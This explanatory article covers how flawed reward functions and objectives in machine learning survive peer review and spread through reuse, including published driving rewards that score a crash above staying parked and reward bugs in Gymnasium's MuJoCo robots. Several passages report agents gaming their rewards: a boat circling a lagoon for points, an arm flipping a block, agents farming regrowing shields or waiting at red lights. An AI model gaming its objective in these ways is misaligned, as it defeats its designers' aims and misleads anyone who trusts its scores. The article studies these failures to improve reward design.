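# Why flawed objectives survive peer review and get reused across papers

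## What an objective is, and the ways it can be wrong

In machine learning, an objective is the measure a study optimises or uses to judge success. It can be a reward that a program is trained to maximise, an error that training reduces, or a score that ranks finished systems. Researchers write the objective as a formula or a few lines of code, and the computer then searches for behaviour that does well on it. The formula stands in for an aim that is harder to state, such as driving safely or fixing a bug in a program. A system can therefore score well without achieving the aim, and with no visible sign of failure. Some objectives with this flaw have passed peer review, entered shared software, and been reused in later papers for years.

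### Rewards, losses and scores

Many of the known cases come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The environment is the simulated or software world in which the agent acts, together with its reward. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number calculated by the reward function. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state.

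The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at a task. The standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the simplest form, which for a whole attempt is

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the final step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many studies also discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a number γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The same chapter warns against using the reward to teach technique. A chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game, so Sutton and Barto would reward only the win.

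Systems that learn from examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs, are usually trained with a loss function. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, and training adjusts the system to reduce it. After training, researchers compute an evaluation score, such as the share of correct answers on examples they kept out of training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which later papers use to compare methods. Sometimes a program or a second model, called a verifier, checks each answer and issues the reward, as when a test suite runs on code written by a language model.

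In a single study, researchers may train an agent on one objective and judge its success by another. For example, they might train a driving agent on a weighted sum of speed, lane position and collisions, then report the share of routes it completed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends that the return under the true reward match the paper's main performance measure wherever possible. If a paper reports only a separate measure, readers cannot tell whether a poor score means that the agent learned badly or that it learned well from a bad reward. Still, that measure may be the only number in the paper that could expose a faulty reward.

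### Three kinds of fault

A specification error is a gap between what the designers wanted and what the written objective rewards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

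Knox and colleagues propose a test that can establish such an error on paper. Take two attempts, A and B, that people would rank without hesitation, and compute the return of each. The objective passes only if

A is worse than B exactly when G(A) < G(B).

If a reward puts even one pair in the wrong order, it is flawed, though this doesn't show how much harm the flaw does. The test requires a complete statement of the reward but no training run.

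An implementation error is a difference between the objective in the paper and the one the code computes. The formula may be correct, so finding the error requires comparing the code with the paper or running the code on inputs whose correct reward or loss is known. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) searched complaints posted on code repositories and published reproduction attempts, and confirmed 92 mismatches between paper and code across 72 papers. Of the mismatches, 24% were in the loss. Because someone had already reported each mismatch, these figures can't be used to estimate how common mismatches are in papers generally. The count also excludes ordinary bugs.

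Such gaps can arise without carelessness. Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that a paper's author may not have written the code, that descriptions may be simplified for readability, and that late code changes may never reach the manuscript. They also tested 22 language models on finding these mismatches, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found only 46.7% of the real ones, though both now have stronger successors. In bioinformatics, *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) reports an average inconsistency of about 22.4% between method descriptions and public code across 44 projects.

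In the remaining kind of fault, the formula is right and the code matches it, but a measure that suited its first use is wrong for a later one. Video game scores are a common example, because game designers made them to guide and entertain human players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the depths and carry it back out. Agents succeed so rarely that rewarding success alone teaches them nothing, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the amulet.

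Evidence for this fault comes from comparing a measure's original use with a later one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a score as valid only for a stated inference under stated conditions. A critic therefore has to identify what the first users concluded from the measure and which conditions that conclusion depended on, then show that one of those conditions fails in the new setting. The later use is also a specification error, because the borrowed measure misses the new aim. This fault deserves separate treatment because the original paper contains no mistake.

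Whether a loophole counts as a fault can depend on what a paper claims. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, they are asking whether an algorithm can achieve the objective it was given, and an agent that exploits a loophole has done so. But a loophole is a fault for a researcher who wants stacked blocks, because the agent can earn the reward without stacking them. The same reward can therefore support a claim about how well an algorithm optimizes without supporting the claim that an agent learned the intended task.

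### A race that the agent never finishes

For example, a racing agent might earn 1 point each time it passes a checkpoint and 10 points for finishing. The course has five checkpoints and takes 30 steps, and finishing ends the attempt, so a completed race earns 5 + 10 = 15 points. Three of the checkpoints lie close together, and the agent can circle through them every 10 steps, collecting 3 points a lap. If an attempt can last up to 100 steps, circling earns up to 10 × 3 = 30 points.

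The code runs without errors. The learning curve, which plots return against training time, rises past 15 and settles near 30. The agent has not finished a race since it discovered the loop, but a reader who saw only the curve would think it was an excellent racer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Knox and colleagues object that the term unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward function.

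The time limit matters as much as the points, although it appears nowhere in the reward formula.

| Steps allowed | Return from finishing | Return from circling |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 12 |
| 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 15 | 30 |
| 200 | 15 | 60 |

Raising the prize for finishing from 10 to 30 would fix the 100-step version, where finishing would then earn 35, but not the 200-step version.

Any of the three faults could produce this circling agent. If the designers wrote down a reward for every pass through a checkpoint and a 100-step limit, they made a specification error. If the paper states that each checkpoint gives a reward only once per race, but the code doesn't record which ones the agent has passed, they made an implementation error. Or the original designers may have stopped every attempt at 40 steps, a limit at which finishing was the better choice, and a second group may have reused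 the reward with a limit of 100. Watching the agent would show that something is wrong, but identifying the fault would require the paper, the code and the history of the reward.

The example simplifies a real one. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. Clark and Amodei had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark. As Dharna and colleagues point out, the agent would probably not have learned to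 circle on a track without the lagoon, so nobody can judge a reward function apart from its environment.

A theorem in *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* suggests that a loophole of this sort is nearly always possible. A substitute reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return it gives while lowering the return under the true reward. When the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, no substitute is unhackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem shows only that a harmful policy exists, and a particular training run may never reach it. If the set of policies is finite, there are useful pairs of true and substitute rewards that are unhackable.

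### Reward shaping and when it is safe

Awarding points for checkpoints was sensible because an untrained agent might drive at random for a very long time before it crossed a finish line, and it would learn nothing until then if only finishing were rewarded. Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour thought to help, on top of the reward for the outcome itself.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how easily an objective can go wrong. In one example, a bicycle loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1 point, so a bicycle that goes back and forth forever collects more points than one that reaches the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and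 Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal but didn't penalise it for heading away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The remedy is to charge for lost progress at the same rate as one pays for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express roughly how promising that state is. For a move from state s to state s′ the extra reward is

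F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount from before. Adding up the discounted extra rewards over an attempt of T steps cancels every intermediate term and leaves

γ^T Φ(end) − Φ(start).

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(start), whatever the agent does along the way. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In the bicycle problem, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back earns −4. The round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping.

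The same repair works on the racing agent. Suppose the true reward is 10 for finishing, γ is 1, and the potential is the number of checkpoints between the starting line and the agent's current position, dropping to zero when the attempt ends. A full race earns five points of shaping and loses them at the end, for a return of 10. Each lap of the loop earns 3 points and loses them as the agent circles back behind the loop's first checkpoint, so circling earns nothing under any time limit.

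Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other addition to the reward may change which policy is best, except one that only rescales the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for common learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of how good each state is, so poorly chosen shaping can still make learning slow.

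Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the underlying reward, so it also preserves any error in that reward. Designers also don't always use this safe form. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular benchmark for teams of agents, originally rewarded them for damaging enemy units and their shields, some of which grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of finishing the enemy off. A potential-based version would have subtracted reward for every point of shield that returned.

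### From a first paper to a default setting

An objective usually begins as one group's practical choice. Knox and colleagues suspect that reward design by trial and error is widespread, with researchers writing a reward, training an agent, then adjusting the reward's weights and retraining until they are satisfied with the agent's behaviour. The final weights suit the learning algorithm, training length and version of the environment used in that process. Their effect elsewhere is unknown, and later comparisons that reuse them will tend to favour the original algorithm.

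When the group releases its code, the objective becomes a function in a file, and that function may already differ from the published formula. Other programmers may rewrite the function for a different software framework. Baumgärtner and Gurevych included such unofficial versions in their search because researchers might build experiments on them.

The function becomes more widely used once it enters a shared library or benchmark package, where it is the default reward unless somebody changes it. A new author loads the environment by name, cites the first paper for its definition and compares results with published numbers. Keeping the default makes the comparison look fair and avoids rerunning every earlier method. Reviewers are short of time and rarely have reason to question a definition that the field appears to have settled. Maintainers sometimes fix a default, as they did with the StarCraft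 shields, but scores from before and after the fix then come from different objectives under the same benchmark name. A later paper can therefore cite one objective, use a second and compare its results with scores obtained under a third.

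## Autonomous driving: published rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Knox and colleagues examined a set of published rewards for self-driving cars and calculated which behaviour each one favours. They released this audit as a preprint in 2021 and published the final version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They gathered the 13 papers they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, then added six from respected venues that specialise in driving. From these 19 they chose ten "focus papers" and reconstructed each one's full reward, usually by writing to its authors. They describe the choice of the ten as arbitrary, so the results don't reliably show how common flawed rewards are across the field.

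### Eight checks

The team then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. An attribute here is anything the reward measures, such as speed or collisions.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 shaped the reward, and 2 more arguably did |
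| Preference order | People and the reward rank two drives differently | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 testable rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a bad habit that raises their return | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | All 10 focus papers |
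| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until trained agents behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount, the ending conditions or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 focus papers |

The shaping terms rewarded habits of careful driving, such as steering straight or keeping to the centre of the lane. These habits are sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the focus papers used shaping. None separated the shaping from the true reward or showed that it left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping would. The only loophole the audit identified was in one of the eight, a paper on a racing game, which reported that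 its cars always tried to stay in the middle of the track and so missed the best line.

The result for missing attributes deserves less weight because it depends on Knox and colleagues' own list of what a driving reward should cover, including fuel, wear on the car and passenger experience. They call the exercise of drawing up this list highly subjective.

### A crash halfway against a parked car

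To check the preference order, the team compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one where the car never leaves its parking place. They assumed anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten focus papers. In the tenth, collisions appeared impossible.

The estimates assume good driving up to the crash and no discounting. Where a paper gave too little information about route length, the team assumed 1 km.

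| Task and year of paper | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town driving with traffic lights, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
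| Intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rewards rank the crash below parking. The racing game is a special case because nobody should hold a video game to road-safety standards. For the crowd-driving reward, the audit's appendix gives a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed on the penalty. The audit's later figures for this reward follow from a crash return of about −2,342. The order is the same with either value.

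The roundabout reward ranks crashing above staying parked because the points for driving far outweigh the crash penalty. It gives 5 points per time step, a tenth of a second, for driving at 5 metres per second. A car that crashes halfway along the route has driven for 125 steps and earned 625 points. It loses 12.5 points for elapsed time, 1 for leaving the lane and 10 for the crash, which leaves 601.5. A parked car loses 50 points for elapsed time. The crash penalty would have to exceed 661.5 points, about 66 times its published size, for staying parked to score higher than crashing.

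Under all seven failing rewards, arriving earns two to three times as much as crashing, but crashing still earns more than staying parked. This matters when the car can't be sure of arriving, because driving has a higher expected return than staying parked however likely a crash is.

The 2020 traffic-light reward still ranks the crash drive above staying parked when the discount is included, as it was in training for nearly all of these papers. At that reward's discount of 0.99 per step, the crash drive earns about 99.8 and the parked car about 15.8. The crash comes 600 steps into the drive, so discounting cuts its 1-point penalty to about 0.002.

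### The crash rate at which parking becomes the better choice

A reward can put the three outcomes in the right order and still tolerate far too much risk. Knox and colleagues measured this tolerance with an indifference point, a standard idea from utility theory. Suppose a car that sets out arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and parking have the same expected return when

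G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(crash)].

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) drives for every crash. Each completed drive covers the whole route, of length L, and each crash drive covers half of it, so the distance per collision is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L.

If a reward gives 10 for arriving, −5 for crashing and 0 for parking, driving and parking score the same when the probability of arriving is p = 5/15, or one arrival for every two crashes. On a 1 km route, that is (0.5 + 0.5) × 1 = 1.0 km per collision, counting half the route for each trip that ends in a crash. A car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by parking. Raising the crash penalty to 1,000 raises p to 1,000/1,010, or 100 arrivals per crash, and the distance to 100.5 km per collision.

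Under the intersection reward, driving and staying parked score equally at one collision per 0.11 km, or about five successful crossings per crash. Under the crowd-driving reward, the strictest of the nine, they score equally at one collision per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with an estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. They took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers of that age and multiplied the risk by 37 to account for drunkenness, which gives roughly 2,000 km per collision. Even the strictest reward would still favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this teenager. The example reward would need a crash penalty of about 20,000 to hold a car to the teenager's crash rate.

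The human figures are rough, partly because they leave out crashes nobody reported to the police, but only a very large error could account for a 2,000-fold gap.

The size of the penalty also affects a car that always chooses to drive, because it determines how much crash risk is worth taking to arrive early. Suppose the example reward adds 1 point for an early arrival, and a car that would otherwise be certain to arrive safely can earn the point by speeding up and risking a crash. With a crash penalty of 5, speeding up raises the expected reward as long as the risk of a crash is below 6.25%. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%.

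Designers need some basis for the numbers in a reward function other than how their agents behave. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

### The case for a small crash penalty

The main defence of lenient rewards is that a heavy crash penalty can teach a car not to move. With the penalty of 1,000, an untrained car that crashes on half its drives has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495 if it drives and 0 if it stays parked. It will learn to stay parked, and so won't get the driving experience it needs to improve. Driving has a higher expected reward than parking only when the risk of a crash is below about 1%.

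Later work gives this defence some support. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a baseline whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, and the car settled at a speed close to zero. That is weak evidence, because the baseline didn't reward progress, so standing still was the best policy. Another baseline rewarded forward driving but often drove too cautiously because its large safety penalties dominated. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) openly accept the defence in *CaRL*, and keep the crash penalty small so that, early in training, the agent doesn't lose reward by starting to drive.

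Knox and colleagues reply that designers have other ways to deal with the problem, such as starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. They also point out that no fixed penalty suits all of training, because a penalty just low enough to let a beginner move will be too weak for a skilled driver. They would therefore define the true reward using the risk tolerance people want on real roads. Training could start with a smaller crash penalty and raise it to the true value as the car improves.

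They did not test this scheme and list a demonstration as future work. Jaeger and colleagues describe a related case in which the reward only penalized collisions and leaving the road. The car learned to drive anyway, partly because its training also included imitation of recorded driving. But the simulated traffic replayed recordings and would run into a stationary car, so parking wasn't safe either.

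This defence justifies a lenient crash penalty early in training, but not publishing that penalty as the definition of good driving, which later authors may copy.

### How trial and error hides a bad reward

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned the weights or terms by trial and error. The practice extends beyond driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced users of reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

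This process removes the faults that designers can see in the car's behaviour and leaves the rest. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why they found no catastrophic loopholes, because designers would have changed the reward again if the car had driven in circles. But if the trained car usually arrives, nothing prompts the designer to check whether the reward ranks a crash above staying parked. Good behaviour may also show only that the reward suits one training setup.

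A reward that works with one training setup can fail with another. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a popular driving agent from 2021, with its original reward. The agent scored 34 out of 100 on their benchmark when each learning update used 256 samples. With 1,024 samples per update, the score fell to 2, and on many routes the agent settled on not driving at all. With their own simpler reward, the same increase in samples raised the score from 21 to 38.

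Booth and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true measure is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team tested 5,196 such rewards with a standard learning algorithm, ranked them by the true measure, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

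The rankings were nearly unrelated. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, changing the discount or the learning rate gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, most of the correlations were also close to zero. One reward led to about 232,000 steps without hunger over all of training under one algorithm and 107 steps under another. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each ranking averaged only ten runs per reward. But when the team repeated the most extreme cases with many more runs, the differences remained statistically significant.

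They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. For 53% of the final rewards, the best policy under the reward did worse on the true measure than it should have in at least one arrangement of food and water. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were close together, so a designer who tested only that layout would have seen nothing wrong.

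Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is partly excusable because the organisers had asked for one good agent, not a reward that others could reuse. But published rewards do get reused, and their designers often work in the same way.

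In the interviews, most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, without considering how they would add up. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. The same habit could explain the flaws in many of the driving rewards. A crash penalty of 10 is larger than a speed reward of 5, but the car collects the speed reward 125 times before the crash.

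Knox and colleagues accept tuning a shaping reward if the designers keep it separate from the true reward. They also accept changing the true reward when the designers have learned something about what they want by watching an agent. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn.

### Details missing from the papers

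Only one of the ten focus papers, on the 2018 town-driving agent, gave everything a reader would need to repeat the crash calculation: the full reward, discount, ending conditions and time step. Each of these can change the result. For example, if a car receives a speed reward at every step, halving the time step doubles its total speed reward over the same period but leaves a one-off crash penalty unchanged.

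The original researchers could not always supply details missing from their papers. The highway paper's first author didn't know how long a time step lasted in the simulation, so Knox and colleagues assumed a thirtieth of a second. The 2017 town-driving paper's first author could say only that the discount was probably 0.99. For the 2020 traffic-light reward, Knox and colleagues learned through correspondence that no training drive had ended in success, because each one continued along a new stretch of road until the car failed. They suspect that incomplete descriptions are correlated with faulty rewards, but they haven't tested this.

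### Rewards since the audit

A year after the journal version, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found the same habits. Most of the driving papers it covered simply added up their reward terms, and many of the rest used hand-set weights. Nine of the reviewed papers left out comfort. The review also presents at least five of the audit's focus papers as examples of current methods.

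The review also points out that if a reward penalizes every second of delay, a car stuck behind an obstacle may eventually lose more reward by waiting than by driving into it. In the roundabout reward, the penalty for ten seconds of waiting equals the crash penalty.

Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method for validating rewards, the set of eight checks, and they consider some of these impractical to carry out by hand. Comparing a crash with a parked car takes only two sums, though looking for every behaviour that a reward might encourage is a large job. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends that comparison into a general score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's preferences.

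Reward shaping also remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists rewards for heading alignment and smooth steering among the usual terms. Another term gives a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car can earn indefinitely by staying parked.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, one of the faulty rewards, the 2020 traffic-light reward by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, set the dominant pattern for leading reinforcement-learning agents in CARLA. Hand-written rules calculate a desired speed, position and heading, and the agent gets more reward the closer it comes to them. Roach, GRI and Think2Drive later adopted this general design.

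Roach's reward has a loophole. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car waiting there earns the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and green for short ones, and some agents learned to wait through the green light for the next red. Most stopped doing this later in training, but the finished agents still slowed down as they approached green lights. Jaeger and colleagues discovered this while retraining the agent, four years after its publication.

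Newer rewards are often simpler, and some do rank a crash below staying parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision, so a car that crashes and never arrives scores below a parked one. But the drive continues after a collision, so a car that crashes once and then reaches its goal earns 0.25, more than a parked car earns.

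*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) awards 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terms and scoring a parked car at zero, driving and staying parked score the same when the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist once per 1.1 routes. This calculation covers only the reward, and a method designed for safety may limit risk by other means.

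*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the opposite approach and sets a crash penalty meant to outweigh everything else. It also penalises unnecessary stops, so whether a crash scores worse than a long wait depends on how long the car can stay stopped.

Some recent projects train with a range of crash penalties. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) takes most of its reward terms from Gigaflow, a 2025 system in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Each car receives a random crash weight between 0 and 1, so that the traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers. Passing a waypoint earns 0.25 points, and a crash at 10 metres per second deducts at most 2, the reward for eight waypoints. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a similar formula with weights up to 3, so the same crash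 deducts up to 4 points, while reaching a goal earns 1. Sisask's agent receives its weights as an input, so a user can later ask for a careful driver. The crash test then applies to the weight the user picks.

These cases are too few and too varied to give a failure rate comparable to the audit's seven out of nine, but they show that the fault persists in recent work. Jaeger and colleagues cite the audit, yet their own reward also scores a crash above staying parked. It gives 100 points for completing a route and subtracts 1 for a collision, which ends the drive, so a crash halfway earns about 49 points and a parked car earns none.

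The resulting agent is still much safer than Roach, scoring 0.36 for vehicles and 0.01 for pedestrians on the benchmark's collision measures, against Roach's 2.42 and 0.45. It also trained on about 30 times as much data, so the improvement can't all be due to the reward. A reward that fails the crash test gives a car no reason to stay parked when driving is too dangerous, but a car trained on it can still drive well, particularly where a collision would lose it half the route.

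The flaw here comes from the benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately matched their reward to CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. With a typical factor of 0.65, a car that collides once and stops for good halfway along the route scores 50 × 0.65 = 32.5, while a parked car scores 0. A competing benchmark, nuPlan, sets the score to zero after a collision, so crashing can't score higher than staying parked.

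## Simulated robots: reward terms that were silently missing or always on

The driving reward formulas were themselves wrong, so a reader with the full formula could find the fault by hand. In a popular set of simulated robots, the documented reward was mostly sensible, but the software computed a different one. It often left out the penalty for forceful contact with the ground, and it gave the bonus for staying upright even to robots that had just fallen.

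The robots move in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies push, slide and collide. OpenAI included a set of MuJoCo tasks in Gym, the library of environments it released in 2016, and the Farama Foundation now maintains them in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. In the best-known tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forwards. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and Humanoid have two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah runs in two dimensions. Farama estimates that "hundreds if not thousands" of academic papers have used these environments.

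### Six versions of the same robots

The number in a name such as Ant-v3 identifies the version of the environment.

| Version | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2016 | First release |
| 1 | Soon after | Corrected configuration errors and let attempts last 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 2018 | New link to the simulator, through a package called mujoco-py |
| 3 | 2018 | Users could change the reward weights and parts of the robot |
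| 4 | 2022 | Replaced mujoco-py with Google DeepMind's own package and dropped some of the options |
| 5 | 2024 | Corrected the reward faults and restored the options |

The version number in a Gym task name, such as Ant-v3, doesn't determine everything that affects the reward. Gym supplies the task and the reward formula, but MuJoCo, which has its own version numbers, supplies the forces. Two groups can therefore run Ant-v3 on different MuJoCo releases and publish different objectives under the same name.

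Farama's notes on version 5 and its pages on the individual robots list these faults in the rewards and their logs:

| Fault | Robots | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty always zero because the simulator no longer calculated the forces | Ant, Humanoid | 2 and 3, on MuJoCo 2.0 or later |
| Contact penalty left out by default | Ant | 4 |
| Contact penalty always zero because of a bug | Humanoid | 4 |
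| Healthy bonus paid even when the robot was unhealthy | Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid | Before 5 |
| Log entry for the control penalty sometimes held the contact penalty | Ant | Before 5 |

### One step of the Ant reward

On the documentation page for the task, Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the default reward for a single step works out as

r = 1 + Δx/Δt − 0.5 × (a₁² + … + a₈²) − 0.0005 × (f₁² + … + f₇₈²).

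The ant should earn the healthy bonus of 1 only while its torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. Its forward speed is Δx/Δt, where Δx is the distance covered and Δt is 0.05 seconds. The control penalty discourages large torques, a, at the eight joints. The contact penalty uses 78 readings, f, of outside forces, six for each of 13 body parts, and the software clips each reading to between −1 and 1.

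Suppose that in one step the ant moves forward 0.1 metres, applies a torque of 0.5 at every joint, and lands on two feet so hard that all 12 of their readings hit the limit. The speed term is 0.1/0.05 = 2, the control penalty is 0.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 1, and the contact penalty is 0.0005 × 12 = 0.006.

- With the contact term: 1 + 2 − 1 − 0.006 = 1.994
- Without it: 1 + 2 − 1 = 2

Over the 1,000 steps of a full attempt, that is 1,994 points against 2,000, a difference of 0.3%. Even if every reading were at its limit on every step, the penalty would be 0.039 a step, or 39 points per attempt. Results usually vary by much more than that between training runs, so nobody would notice the missing term from a learning curve.

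The term has a weakness even when the software computes it correctly. The ant weighs 911 grams, so by a rough calculation standing still puts about 2.2 newtons on each foot, and the vertical reading exceeds its limit before the ant moves. The term therefore penalizes a heavy landing little more than standing. This specification error is separate from the implementation error, and restoring the term in version 5 didn't remove it.

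It is less clear how much the missing penalty mattered for Humanoid, because the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page describes the penalty's cap of 10 in two different ways. The formula applies the cap to the squared force before multiplying it by a weight of 0.0000005, which would limit the penalty to 0.000005 a step. The list of settings applies the cap to the penalty itself, which would allow up to 10 points a step, twice the robot's healthy bonus.

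### A bonus for the step on which the robot falls

Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid all receive a fixed bonus for each step on which they are healthy, which roughly means upright. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, for example, defines a hopper as healthy if its height is above 0.7 metres and its torso leans no more than 0.2 radians. Before version 5, the software gave the bonus on every step, healthy or not.

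In the default setup this error is small, because an attempt ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy. The robot gets one extra bonus, worth 1 point for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant and 5 points for Humanoid. A hopper that falls on step 20 gets 20 points in bonuses instead of 19, while one that stays up for all 1,000 steps correctly gets 1,000. Without discounting, the error adds the same amount to every attempt that ends in a fall, so it leaves their order unchanged and slightly narrows the gap between falling and staying up. Farama reports that the correction makes learning faster, which is plausible early in training, when attempts are short and the extra bonus is a larger share of the return.

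A correctly applied bonus can distort a score far more. The bonus is a form of reward shaping that isn't potential-based, so nothing guarantees that the robot will do best by walking. A humanoid that stood in place for a full attempt would earn 5,000 points in bonuses, minus a small penalty for torque. In *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026), two standard learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, averaged 4,988 and 4,964 points on Humanoid-v5. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the robots walked well and sometimes fell or did little more than stand.

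### Logs that hid the error

An environment can report each term of the reward separately, along with the total the agent receives. The entries for individual terms don't affect training, but they are the obvious place to look for a missing term. In Ant, the entry for the control penalty sometimes contained the contact penalty instead. Somebody investigating the contact term could have found a plausible number under the wrong name, or a zero where the control penalty belonged.

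Farama also corrected log entries that showed the control penalty before it was multiplied by its weight, and Ant and Humanoid positions that were one simulation step out of date. Until version 5, Hopper and Walker2d did not log their reward terms separately, so a user who wanted to check whether a fallen hopper still received its bonus had to work it out from the total reward or read the code.

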